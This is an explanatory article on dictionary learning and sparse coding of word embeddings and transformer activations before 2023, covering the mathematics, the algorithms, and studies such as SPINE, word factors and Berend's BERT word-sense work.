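# Dictionary learning on transformer activations before 2023

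## What dictionary learning does to an activation vector

Dictionary learning approximates each vector in a large collection as a sum of a few directions. It learns the full set of directions, called the dictionary, from the collection itself. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing developed the method for images and sound. From 2020 onward, a few groups tried it on transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, hoping to turn the long lists of numbers inside such a network into something a person can read. The method became widely known in 2023, when larger studies used a variant called the sparse autoencoder. The earlier trials were small and used several different algorithms, but most of them relied on the same mathematics.

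### What a transformer layer outputs

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "left" can reflect whether the word refers to departing or to a hand. The feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one token in its context is an activation vector, which older papers call a contextualized embedding. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each activation vector has 768 entries. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 120 activation vectors, or 92,160 numbers.

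Each sublayer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, it is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Other authors call the same vector the hidden state.

The MLP in each layer expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one, typically four times the length, whose entries are called neurons. It applies a simple non-linear function to each entry separately, then projects the result back down. A model with a 768-dimensional residual stream therefore typically has 3,072 neurons per layer. Experimenters have applied dictionary learning to both vectors, which differ in how much one should expect to learn from a single entry.

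Individual coordinates of the residual stream should carry little meaning on their own. Every sublayer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the stream and all those matrices together changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. The architecture therefore doesn't tie concepts to particular coordinates. Trained models can still have unusual coordinates, however. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. Models they trained with random rotations built in worked just as well, so the unusual coordinates seem to be a by-product of training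 that the computation doesn't need.

MLP neurons are different because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. A single neuron could therefore have its own meaning, and some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

### More features than dimensions

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, which researchers at Anthropic demonstrated in toy networks in 2022. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more features than that must use directions that overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this helps only if each feature is rarely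 active. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, so if features were active often, the interference would cancel the benefit.

Elhage and colleagues give some reason to expect crowding in the residual stream in particular. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above. All information passing from the lower layers to the upper ones goes through the stream.

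Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard tool, finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, so it cannot find more directions than the data have dimensions. Suppose three features in a plane are represented by the unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. PCA can return at most two directions, whatever the dataset. They might be the first two features, or the third feature and a perpendicular direction that matches none of them. Likewise, PCA on 768-dimensional vectors finds at most 768 directions, however many features there are. Even when there are fewer features than dimensions, PCA can miss some of them because features need not be perpendicular.

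### The model and the objective

Dictionary learning drops both restrictions. It assumes that each activation vector x has the form

x = Φα + ε

Here Φ is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary elements, α lists the coefficient for each element, and ε is a small error. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, apply this equation to BERT. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than x has dimensions. The equation alone then does not determine α, since infinitely many choices of α rebuild the same x. Dictionary learning therefore also assumes that α is sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients differ from zero. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, illustrate the usual proportions with patches of 10 by 10 pixels. The vectors have 100 dimensions,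 the dictionary might have 200 elements, and each patch might use about ten.

For a given dictionary, the best coefficients are those that minimise

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but the L1 sum is convex, so any local minimum in the search for coefficients is also a global one. Mairal and colleagues add that the L1 penalty has generally worked better in practice. No formula connects λ to the number of non-zero coefficients, so experimenters have to find a workable value by trial and error.

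To see what the L1 penalty does, suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions above and the input is (1.2, 1.6). The third element with coefficient 2 reconstructs the input exactly, with a penalty of 2. The first two elements, with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6, also reconstruct it exactly, but with a penalty of 2.8. A mixture of the two solutions with coefficient t on the third element, for t between 0 and 2, has a penalty of 2.8 − 0.4t. Using the third element alone therefore gives the smallest penalty of any exact solution.

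The absolute value produces this result. If the penalty were the sum of the squared coefficients instead, it would be 4 for the single element and also 4 (1.44 + 2.56) for the pair. The lowest penalty, 2, would come from combining all three elements, with coefficients 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Squaring penalizes large coefficients heavily and small ones very little, so it favors spreading the vector across many elements, while the L1 penalty favors using few.

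Even in this small case, the penalty shrinks the coefficient. With λ at 0.1, the minimum lies at 1.9 instead of 2, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the slight reconstruction error. The same shrinkage appears in later tests of sparse autoencoders. The method can also misidentify the features that produced the input. If the first two features were active together at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, it would still return the third element, because that gives the lowest combined error and penalty. It recovers the true features only if the data are sparse in the way it assumes.

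### Two alternating steps

In practice nobody knows the dictionary in advance, so the method has to find Φ and α together. The joint problem is not convex, but finding either one is convex when the other is held fixed, and the classical approach alternates between solving for each.

**Inferring the coefficients.** With the dictionary fixed, a simple method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It starts from a guess, often all zeros, and repeats two operations. First it moves the coefficients a short way in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error:

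z = α + tΦᵀ(x − Φα)

where t is the step size. The product Φᵀ(x − Φα) measures how well each element lines up with the part of x that the current coefficients leave unexplained. Then it pulls every entry of z toward zero by the amount tλ, and sets to exactly zero any entry smaller than that. This second operation is where the zeros come from.

In the example, with λ = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the first round gives coefficients of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. All three elements are in use because each lines up with the input to some degree. After that, the third coefficient rises by 0.01 per round while the other two fall. It takes about a hundred rounds for those two to reach zero and the third to settle at 1.9, which is slow for a problem with three unknowns.

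The slowness is typical of ISTA, and Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, found a cheap remedy. Their algorithm, FISTA, performs the same two operations but starts each round from a point a little further on, which it gets by extending the line from the previous result through the latest one. The extra arithmetic is negligible. After k rounds the guaranteed bound on the distance from the minimum value shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k. In one image-deblurring test with a known optimum, FISTA needed 275 rounds to reach the accuracy that ISTA reached after 10,000. (Their objective has no ½ in front of the error term, so a λ of 0.2 in their notation corresponds to 0.1 here. Published values of λ are comparable only after a check of this kind.)

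**Updating the dictionary.** This step holds the coefficients fixed and changes the elements. The penalty does not depend on Φ, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem: choose the elements that reconstruct the training vectors with the smallest total squared error. Mairal and colleagues update one element at a time, moving it toward what the other elements do not reconstruct in the vectors that use it. Vectors with a larger coefficient on that element have more influence on the update. If the new element is longer than one, the algorithm scales it back to length one. The coefficients are then out of date, so the algorithm computes them again and repeats the cycle. Mairal and colleagues proved that their version, which processes one vector or small batch at a time, converges to a stationary point of the average objective. This may not be the best possible dictionary, and two runs from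 different starting points may produce different dictionaries.

The penalty works only if the length of the elements is limited, for a reason Hoyer gives in *Non-negative sparse coding*. If every element becomes ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty drops to a tenth. In the running example, the element (6, 8) with a coefficient of 0.2 rebuilds (1.2, 1.6) perfectly with a penalty of 0.2. Without the limit, an optimizer would keep lengthening the elements, and the coefficients would become tiny without becoming sparse.

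Many versions also require the coefficients to be zero or positive. Hoyer argues that elements with signed coefficients can cancel each other out, which conflicts with the idea of building a whole from its parts. A positive coefficient is also easier to interpret, as the degree to which something is present. However, opposites then need separate elements. With signed coefficients, the input (−1.2, −1.6) is −2 times the third element, but no non-negative combination of the three elements produces it. Hoyer also required the data and the dictionary to be non-negative. Yun and colleagues could not do that because activation vectors contain negative numbers, so they constrained only the coefficients. Two of their elements can therefore still cancel in particular coordinates.

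### One pass instead of many

A sparse autoencoder keeps the model and the penalty but replaces the iterative search with a small neural network. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues use, it computes the coefficients c and the reconstruction x̂ as

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the coefficients are never negative. The rows of M are the dictionary elements, each scaled to length one for the reason Hoyer gave, and b is a learned list of offsets. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on c, and gradient descent updates M and b together, without alternating steps. Other versions learn one matrix for computing the coefficients and another for the reconstruction.

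The autoencoder is faster because it gets its coefficients from a single matrix multiplication, while Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of FISTA for each batch of vectors, although about 300 are usually enough. Its encoder has exactly the same form as the first round of ISTA, which computes ReLU(tΦᵀx − tλ) when it starts from zero with non-negative coefficients. In the example, that round left all three elements switched on, and only the later rounds, which the autoencoder lacks, identified which of them was redundant.

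A trained encoder has better weights than that first round, but no weights are good enough for these three directions. Suppose the third coefficient must stay at zero whenever the first or second feature is active alone, at any strength. Then neither feature's direction can increase that coefficient. The third direction is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, so it cannot increase the coefficient either, and the third element is never used. Iterative sparse coding does not have this problem with the same three directions. This example does not show how often such problems occur with real activation vectors, which is an empirical question.

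### From natural images to two different tests

The method came out of research on vision. In 1996 the psychologists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature in the American northwest and trained a dictionary of 192 elements to rebuild them with sparse coefficients. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the elements had become small oriented edge patterns much like the responses of simple cells. Principal components of similar photographs had looked nothing like these patterns. Olshausen and Field tried three sparsity costs, including the absolute value, with similar results, and used log(1 + x²) in the published run. The dictionary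 was not overcomplete by a plain count, since it had 192 elements for 256 pixels, although the algorithm allowed for overcomplete dictionaries. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), dealt particularly with overcomplete codes.

The 1996 paper also reports a smaller experiment that is just as relevant here. Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding together a few components they had chosen, some of them overlapping, and the algorithm recovered those components. They could check this result directly by comparing the dictionary elements with the components that made the data. Nobody knows the right answer for photographs, so they judged those elements by their resemblance to something scientists already recognise.

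Both tests carried over to language models. One is whether a learned dictionary's elements are interpretable, meaning that a person can say what each one responds to. The other is whether they are the true features, meaning the directions that the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues state the second as their formal goal, which is that for every feature of the network, the dictionary should contain an element that points in nearly the same direction. But no one has a list of a language model's features to compare with, so they mostly measure interpretability. A language model writes a short description of the text on which an element is active, then uses the description to predict the element's coefficients on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. The first five elements in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

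A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other, as an experiment in Hoyer's paper helps to show. He built images of 3 by 3 pixels from ten known features, six single bars and four double bars. Sparse coding with ten elements recovered all ten features, but the same method without the sparsity penalty never did, because two single bars already add up to a double bar without any error. The penalty makes a separate element for the double bar worthwhile, since using one coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The double bars were real features in Hoyer's data, so the penalty favored the right answer. If only single bars were real but two of them usually appeared side by side, the penalty would still favor a double-bar element. The method might well learn one, and a person could easily say what it was even though it was never among the features.

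## The source in word embeddings, 2012–2019

Dictionary learning came to transformers from work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Programs such as word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014) process billions of words of text and give each word in the vocabulary one vector, usually with 300 entries. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Unlike a transformer's activation vectors, these vectors are static, so "tie" has the same vector whether it means a piece of clothing or a drawn match.

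The individual dimensions of a word vector are as hard to interpret as those of a residual stream. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the GloVe dimensions with the largest values for "mathematics" and listed the top-scoring words on each. One list began "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses".

### Making the entries readable

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, built readable word vectors directly from counts of which words occur together, by factorising the table of counts into sparse, non-negative parts. They tested the vectors with word intrusion, a task Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for a different kind of text model. A judge sees five words, four that score highest on one entry of the vectors and one that scores low on it. If the entry has a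 clear meaning, the judge can pick out the odd word. Guessing succeeds one time in five.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) started instead from pretrained word vectors, so they did not need the original text. They applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to four sets of vectors. For GloVe and word2vec, they learned 3,000 dictionary elements from 300-dimensional vectors, and over 90% of the coefficients were zero. Instead of capping the length of the elements, they added a small penalty on it, tuned to keep lengths close to one. Each word's list of coefficients became its new vector.

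Judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The sparse vectors also worked better as inputs to other programs, scoring 4.2 points higher on average over seven tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. That gain is weak evidence that the elements are meaningful, because the coefficients are a non-linear function of the original vector, so a simple classifier can make distinctions using 3,000 of them that it could not make using the 300 original entries.

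Two later groups reran the same method and got very different scores. Subramanian and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method. Templeton's *Word Equations* (2020) also used it as a baseline, with vectors from fastText, a program that also takes fragments of words into account.

| Test | Input vectors | Entries tested | Original vectors | Sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four sets | the 25 with the highest variance in each set | 57% | 71% |
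| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 300 of 1,000, at random | 23% | 28% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 300 of 1,000, at random | 26% | 42% |
| Templeton | fastText | random, from 3,000 | 31% | 77% |

The sparse vectors beat the originals in every word intrusion comparison, by 5 to 46 points. The dictionaries differed in size, and the input vectors came from different programs. Templeton also drew intruders at random from the low-scoring words, while the other two groups required an intruder to score high on some other entry. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so an intrusion score from one study is a poor predictor of the score in another. In Templeton's two classification tasks, the sparse vectors gained only about 0.2 points, and accuracy on word analogies fell from 88% to 65%.

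### Word senses as a weighted sum

Faruqui and colleagues gave no reason why word vectors should be sums of a few parts in the first place. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered one, for words with several meanings. They claimed that

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Here v(tie₁) is the vector that the clothing sense would have received if the text had used a separate word for it, v(tie₂) is the corresponding vector for the drawn match, and so on.

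The argument uses a simplified model of how text is generated. A vector c represents the topic at each point in the text and drifts slowly in a random walk. The probability that the next word is w is proportional to exp(c · v(w)), which favours words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c. Arora and colleagues modified this model so that c follows a normal distribution and stays fixed for a short window of words. They then derived that a single linear transformation, the same for all words, approximately recovers a word's vector from the average of its surroundings. This average is computed by averaging the word vectors within each window that contains the word, then averaging across those windows.

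Suppose 60% of the occurrences of "tie" concern clothing (tie₁) and 40% concern drawn matches (tie₂). The average over all the word's windows is then 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the match average. Linear transformations preserve weighted sums, so v(tie) is about 0.6 v(tie₁) + 0.4 v(tie₂), with each sense weighted by how often it occurs.

To check this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair throughout Wikipedia with one invented word, and trained a vector for it. The theory predicts this vector from the two original ones. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 for GloVe and 0.72 for their own embedding method. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the GloVe figure was 0.77. Unlike most word-embedding studies,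 this one had a right answer that the experimenters knew beforehand. However, they tested only whether the new vector matched the predicted sum, not whether sparse coding could recover the two original vectors from it.

Finding the parts is harder because different sets of parts can give the same sum. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by making all words share one dictionary. If a text about clothing is likely to contain "shoe", "jacket" and "tie", a single clothing direction should help rebuild the vectors for all three. They called such directions "atoms of discourse" and learned about 2,000 of them from 300-dimensional vectors. They set a hard limit of five atoms per word instead of using an L1 penalty. Most coefficients were positive, although the method did not require this.

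For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms were these:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two of a word's five atoms often are. They tried letting the limit vary from word to word, but the results were no better. Since the squared coefficients of a word add up to roughly its squared length, a long list must include some small coefficients, which are hard to tell from noise. The group discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning and either were used for a large number of words or had no words close to them. The rest were fairly stable. When the group ran the algorithm again from a different random start, a large fraction of the atoms had a close match in the first run.

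The comparison with people used a task called the police lineup. It covered 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, a hand-made database of English word meanings. College students described each sense with eight related words, such as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark" for one sense of "bat". The algorithm or a person was then given a word and 20 such descriptions, and had to pick out those that belonged to the word. When the algorithm chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in English, the algorithm scored each description against the word's full vector as well as its atoms, so the atoms alone don't account for the result.

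### An autoencoder in 2017

Subramanian and colleagues replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder, called SPINE, five years before the experiments at Conjecture. SPINE computes 1,000 coefficients from each 300-dimensional word vector and uses separate encoder and decoder matrices. They trained it on 15,000 common words, adding random noise to the input so that the coefficients would not depend on small details.

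They called it a k-sparse autoencoder, meaning that only about k units should be active for any input, but they used two penalties to produce the sparsity instead of a fixed limit. An altered ReLU kept every coefficient between 0 and 1. One penalty applied to any unit whose average over all words exceeded 0.15. The other was proportional to c(1 − c) for each coefficient c, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest in the middle, so it pushed coefficients toward 0 or 1.

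Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty and found that it gave less coherent units for the same reconstruction error. One explanation they give is that L1 depends on the total activation, regardless of how it is spread across units. Suppose one unit is fully on for every word and another is never on. Neither unit distinguishes between words, yet the L1 penalty is the same as if each were fully on for half of the words. Their averaging penalty is 0.72 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

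Judges found the intruder 68% of the time with SPINE on GloVe and 75% on word2vec, compared with 28% and 42% for the method of Faruqui and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favoured SPINE, which was tuned on an automatic measure of how well each unit's top words belong together, while the older method kept settings chosen for a word-similarity task. Across seven other tasks, SPINE improved on the original GloVe vectors in six, but on the original word2vec vectors in only three.

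They also noticed that it is easy to make a dictionary readable if nothing else matters. With 2,000 or more units, the intrusion scores rose further, but performance on other tasks dropped sharply. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one unit for every word in the vocabulary. Each unit's meaning would be obvious, but the dictionary would contain no information about how the words are related.

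Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) explicitly drew the link between autoencoders and sparse coding in *xSense*. They trained a SPINE-type autoencoder and pointed out that the columns of its decoder play the same role as the atoms of Arora and colleagues. They then used the sentence around a word to choose among its five most active units and generate a definition of the sense in use.

### Naming the word factors

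*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), is the work closest to the later transformer studies. Bruno Olshausen, who had trained dictionaries on photographs in the 1990s, was a co-author. The group used non-negative sparse coding, with FISTA for the coefficients and λ = 0.5, to learn 1,000 elements from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They called the elements word factors. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card. At each step they sampled words in proportion to their frequency in the text, so common words had more influence on the dictionary.

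To name an element, they multiplied its coefficient for each word by the word's frequency and kept the top words that together made up 20% of the total, typically around 100 words. The list for element 337 began "strongest, funniest, largest, longest, oldest", so they called it "superlative". The list for element 886 began "her, queen, herself, she, actress", and they called it "female". Other names included "medical", "vehicle", "fruit" and "country". The words that made up the other 80% of the total didn't affect the name, so an element could fit its name on the strongest words and respond to something else on the weaker ones. Later researchers kept the idea of naming an element from the inputs that activate it most.

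Once the elements had names, a word's coefficients became a short description of it. The main elements for "apple" were "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". "China" included "ware", the element for porcelain and pottery, because GloVe had ignored capitalization. Some decompositions exposed quirks of the training text. "So" had a "German" element, probably because it is also a German word and the web pages included German text. "King" had a "bedding" element, as in king-size beds, but not in a second set of GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues checked the text and found that in Wikipedia, "king" occurs more than 30 times as often with the top "royal" words as with the top "bedding" words.

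They also tried adding elements to word vectors to turn one word into another. The word vectors had an average length of about 7.2 and the elements had length one, so they multiplied an element by 4 to give it a noticeable effect. The vector for "king" plus 4 times "female" was closest to "queen". "Hospital" plus 4 times "vehicle" gave "ambulance", and "soldier" minus 4 times "military" gave "man". These results show that the elements work as directions and aren't only labels for lists of words. But the group published eight such examples without a success rate, and "queen" was already the second word on the list that gave the "female" element its name.

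Many elements had similar meanings, with several for the past tense alone, so Zhang and colleagues grouped elements that were active on the same words. They measured how strongly each pair was active together, kept only the strongest links for each element, and divided the resulting network with spectral clustering. This technique uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place strongly linked elements near each other, then groups the elements by position with an ordinary clustering algorithm.

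The groups helped with analogy questions, such as "bad is to worse as cheap is to what?" The usual method computes worse − bad + cheap and picks the word with the nearest vector, which here was "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues added the condition that the answer must have a higher coefficient on the relevant group than the words on the other side of the relation. In a gender question, the answer must have a higher coefficient on the "female" group than the male words do. Accuracy with GloVe rose from 72.7% to 78.0%, and three other sets of vectors gained between 1.4 and 3.9 points. Accuracy fell in three of 56 cases, probably because the clustering had failed to group the right elements.

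The comparison isn't quite fair because the improved version was given the relation behind each set of questions, while the usual method has to infer it from the three words in each question. The gain is good evidence that the groups capture gender, tense and comparison, but weak evidence that dictionary learning makes word vectors better at analogies.

Zhang and colleagues could not identify somewhat under 10% of the elements. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary. Others grouped rare words or common words regardless of meaning. They suspected that some would make sense with more effort and that others came from sampling words by frequency. If so, part of the dictionary reflected the training method rather than the language. The 10% figure is their own estimate, since they named the elements themselves without outside judges.

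### A control made of ordinary words

Templeton's main experiment gives a reason to doubt that human ratings and practical tasks could identify the true components of the word vectors. He used the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as dictionary elements rather than learning them, added 11 directions for grammatical properties such as tense, and ran sparse coding. After the grammatical terms, "carbon" came out as 0.79 "nitrogen" plus 0.3 "fossil" plus smaller amounts of "wood", "atoms" and others.

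This dictionary rebuilt the vectors almost as accurately as a learned one. Judges found the intruder 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the learned dictionary, a difference within the margin of error. Because two quite different sets of directions did about equally well on these tests, the tests could not identify either set as the true one. Doing so would have required an independent list of what the vectors represent. WordNet was the closest available, but it records the senses its editors distinguish, and a program trained on word counts may divide the language differently. Templeton concluded that the field had no underlying account of what it means for a word embedding to be interpretable.

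Zhang and colleagues were more concerned that static vectors ignore the context in which a word appears. They suggested applying the method to models such as BERT and mentioned preliminary results in which it worked on several transformers. Two of the group, Chen and Olshausen, applied it to such models with Yun in 2021.

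## Two decompositions of transformer activations in 2020: word senses in BERT and neuron groups in GPT-2

In 2020, a year before Yun and colleagues published their study of BERT, Gábor Berend of the University of Szeged applied dictionary learning to the model to identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. He judged the results by their accuracy on standard tests. Also in 2020, J Alammar released a tool that splits GPT-2's neurons into groups by a related method and draws pictures to help people see what the groups respond to. Neither was trying to recover the model's features, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether these methods can do so.

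### Linking dictionary elements to word senses

In *Sparsity Makes Sense*, Berend (2020) used BERT activations for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which of a word's WordNet meanings applies in a given sentence. WordNet 3.0 sorts its entries into 117,659 sets of synonyms, called synsets, and "bank" belongs to 18 of them. Berend used SemCor, which contains 802,443 tokens of English text, 226,036 of them labeled with WordNet meanings. He ran the text through BERT-large, which has 24 layers and activation vectors of 1,024 entries. Where BERT split a word into pieces, he averaged their vectors.

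He then scaled every vector to length one and ran non-negative sparse coding on all the tokens, labelled or not. The dictionaries had 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 elements, and λ was 0.05. On average a token had roughly 15 to 50 non-zero coefficients, depending on the layer and the size of the dictionary. With 3,000 elements, one layer took about 40 minutes on a server processor. (Berend writes the objective without the ½ in this paper and with it in a later one, giving the same λ both times, so his value is hard to compare with other people's.)

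Up to this point the method has not used the sense labels. They come in when Berend builds a table that links elements to synsets. For each pair, he adds up the element's coefficients on all tokens that carry the synset's label. Dividing every entry by the grand total gives numbers that sum to one, so he can treat them as joint probabilities p(b, s) of an element b and a synset s. The strength of the link is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

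PMI(b, s) = log [ p(b, s) / (p(b) p(s)) ]

Here p(b) is the element's share of the grand total and p(s) is the synset's share. If the element and the synset were independent, p(b, s) would be about p(b) times p(s), and the PMI would be about zero. The normalized version divides the PMI by −log p(b, s), which keeps it between −1 and 1. Berend then replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose the coefficients on labelled tokens add up to 100, and one element accounts for 20 of that total. The table shows its links to three synsets, calculated with natural logarithms.

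| Synset | Total for the synset | Part on this element | PMI | Normalized PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" beside a river | 10 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| "bank" that lends money | 20 | 2 | −0.69 | −0.18, replaced by 0 |
| a very rare synset | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.23 |

The rare synset has the highest plain PMI, although that score might be based on a single token. After normalization, it ranks well below the river bank synset.

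To label a new word, the program computes its coefficients with the dictionary held fixed. For each synset, it multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry in the table and adds the products to get a score. It then predicts the highest-scoring synset among those WordNet lists for the word. If "bank" had a coefficient of 0.3 on the element above, that element would add about 0.16 to the score for the river bank sense and nothing to the score for the lender sense.

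### The scores

The test set combines five benchmarks and has 7,253 labelled words in total. Berend reports F-scores, which equal the percentage of correct answers when a program gives an answer for every word. His best score was 78.8, compared with 65.2 for always choosing a word's most frequent sense.

Part of the 78.8 comes from training on WordNet's definitions, which add 614,435 sense-labelled tokens. The score was 75.7 with SemCor alone and 76.8 with SemCor and the unlabelled definitions. The second score is about level with the 77.0 of GlossBERT, which retrains BERT itself for the task. LMMS, a 2019 system by Daniel Loureiro and Alípio Jorge, is the most useful comparison because one version of it also used only BERT vectors and SemCor. That version scored 73.8, 1.9 points below Berend's SemCor-only score.

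LMMS represents each sense by a centroid, the average of the activation vectors of all tokens labeled with that sense, and assigns a new token to the sense whose centroid matches it best. Berend built a similar baseline, and his sparse method did significantly better than it at every layer of BERT. Dictionary size hardly affected accuracy, so accuracy on this task doesn't indicate how many elements a dictionary should have.

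*Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2023) gives exact English scores for the last four layers. The training data were SemCor plus WordNet's definitions and example sentences. XLM-R is a model trained on many languages.

| Layer | BERT, dense centroids | BERT, sparse with PMI | XLM-R, dense centroids | XLM-R, sparse with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 74.4 | 77.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |
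| 22 | 74.9 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| 23 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 67.5 | 74.3 |
| 24 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 64.5 | 70.1 |

The gain is about 3 points for BERT and 5 to 7 for XLM-R, whose dense centroids were worse to begin with.

Berend also tried the method on parts of speech. He kept the dictionaries learned from SemCor and changed only the table, replacing its synsets with 17 tags such as noun and verb. On four collections of English sentences, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.8%, 89.6% to 92.9%, 91.2% to 94.6% and 90.7% to 93.0%. The most useful layers were now in the middle of the network, between 11 and 14, rather than near the end. These results suggest that the coefficients are useful for more than word senses.

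### Sparsity or mutual information?

In all of these comparisons, the baseline averages dense vectors, while Berend's method uses sparse coefficients and PMI. Either the sparsity or the PMI could be responsible for the gain, so he also tested dense vectors with PMI and sparse coefficients with averaging to help tell which.

When Berend averaged the sparse coefficients instead of using PMI, the scores were clearly lower, and he calls the PMI calculation "a crucial step". The results also "dropped severely" when he tried to adapt PMI to the dense vectors. Taken at face value, the two tests mean that the gain needs both sparse coding and PMI.

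The second test is hard to interpret, however. PMI treats the summed coefficients as shares of a whole, which makes sense only if they are never negative. The entries of a dense activation vector can have either sign, so the sums can cancel or fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Berend does not explain how he handled this. The failure may be due to the negative entries and have little to do with density.

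A simple control could have separated the two. It would give each of the 1,024 coordinates two entries, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. Every token would then have 2,048 non-negative numbers, about half of them non-zero, without any dictionary. If PMI worked nearly as well on these numbers, the dictionary would be adding little. Another control would keep the sparse coding but replace the learned elements with randomly chosen activation vectors, much as Templeton did with ordinary words. Berend's ablations include neither control, so they don't show that the learned directions were better than other directions that also give sparse, non-negative coefficients.

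Normalizing the PMI also added at least 4 points in every layer, more than the gap between dense and sparse in the BERT columns above, although the training data were not quite the same. In Berend's later multilingual experiments, normalizing made little difference to the average.

The score is also little evidence about what single elements mean. A dictionary of 3,000 elements cannot have one for each of 117,659 synsets, and the prediction adds up evidence from dozens of elements. The program could choose the correct sense even if that sense were spread over many elements, none of which meant anything to a person. Berend used no human judges. He did show that sparse coefficients keep enough information about a word in its context to distinguish fine shades of meaning. This was not guaranteed, because the method reduces 1,024 numbers to a few dozen.

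### Seventeen more languages

In the later paper, Berend tested whether sense information learned from English text carries over to other languages. The method uses pairs of matching words from translated sentences to fit a linear map from the other language's vectors to the English ones. In one version, the map can only rotate or reflect the space. To find the sense of a Hungarian word, for example, the method runs the word through the Hungarian model, maps its vector into the English space, encodes it with the English dictionary, and picks a sense using the English table of PMI values. Training uses no Hungarian sense labels.

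The scores below are averages over 17 languages, from Basque to Chinese.

| Models | Dense centroids | Sparse with PMI |
|---|---|---|
| one multilingual model for everything | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| a specialised model for each language | 67.0 | 68.5 |

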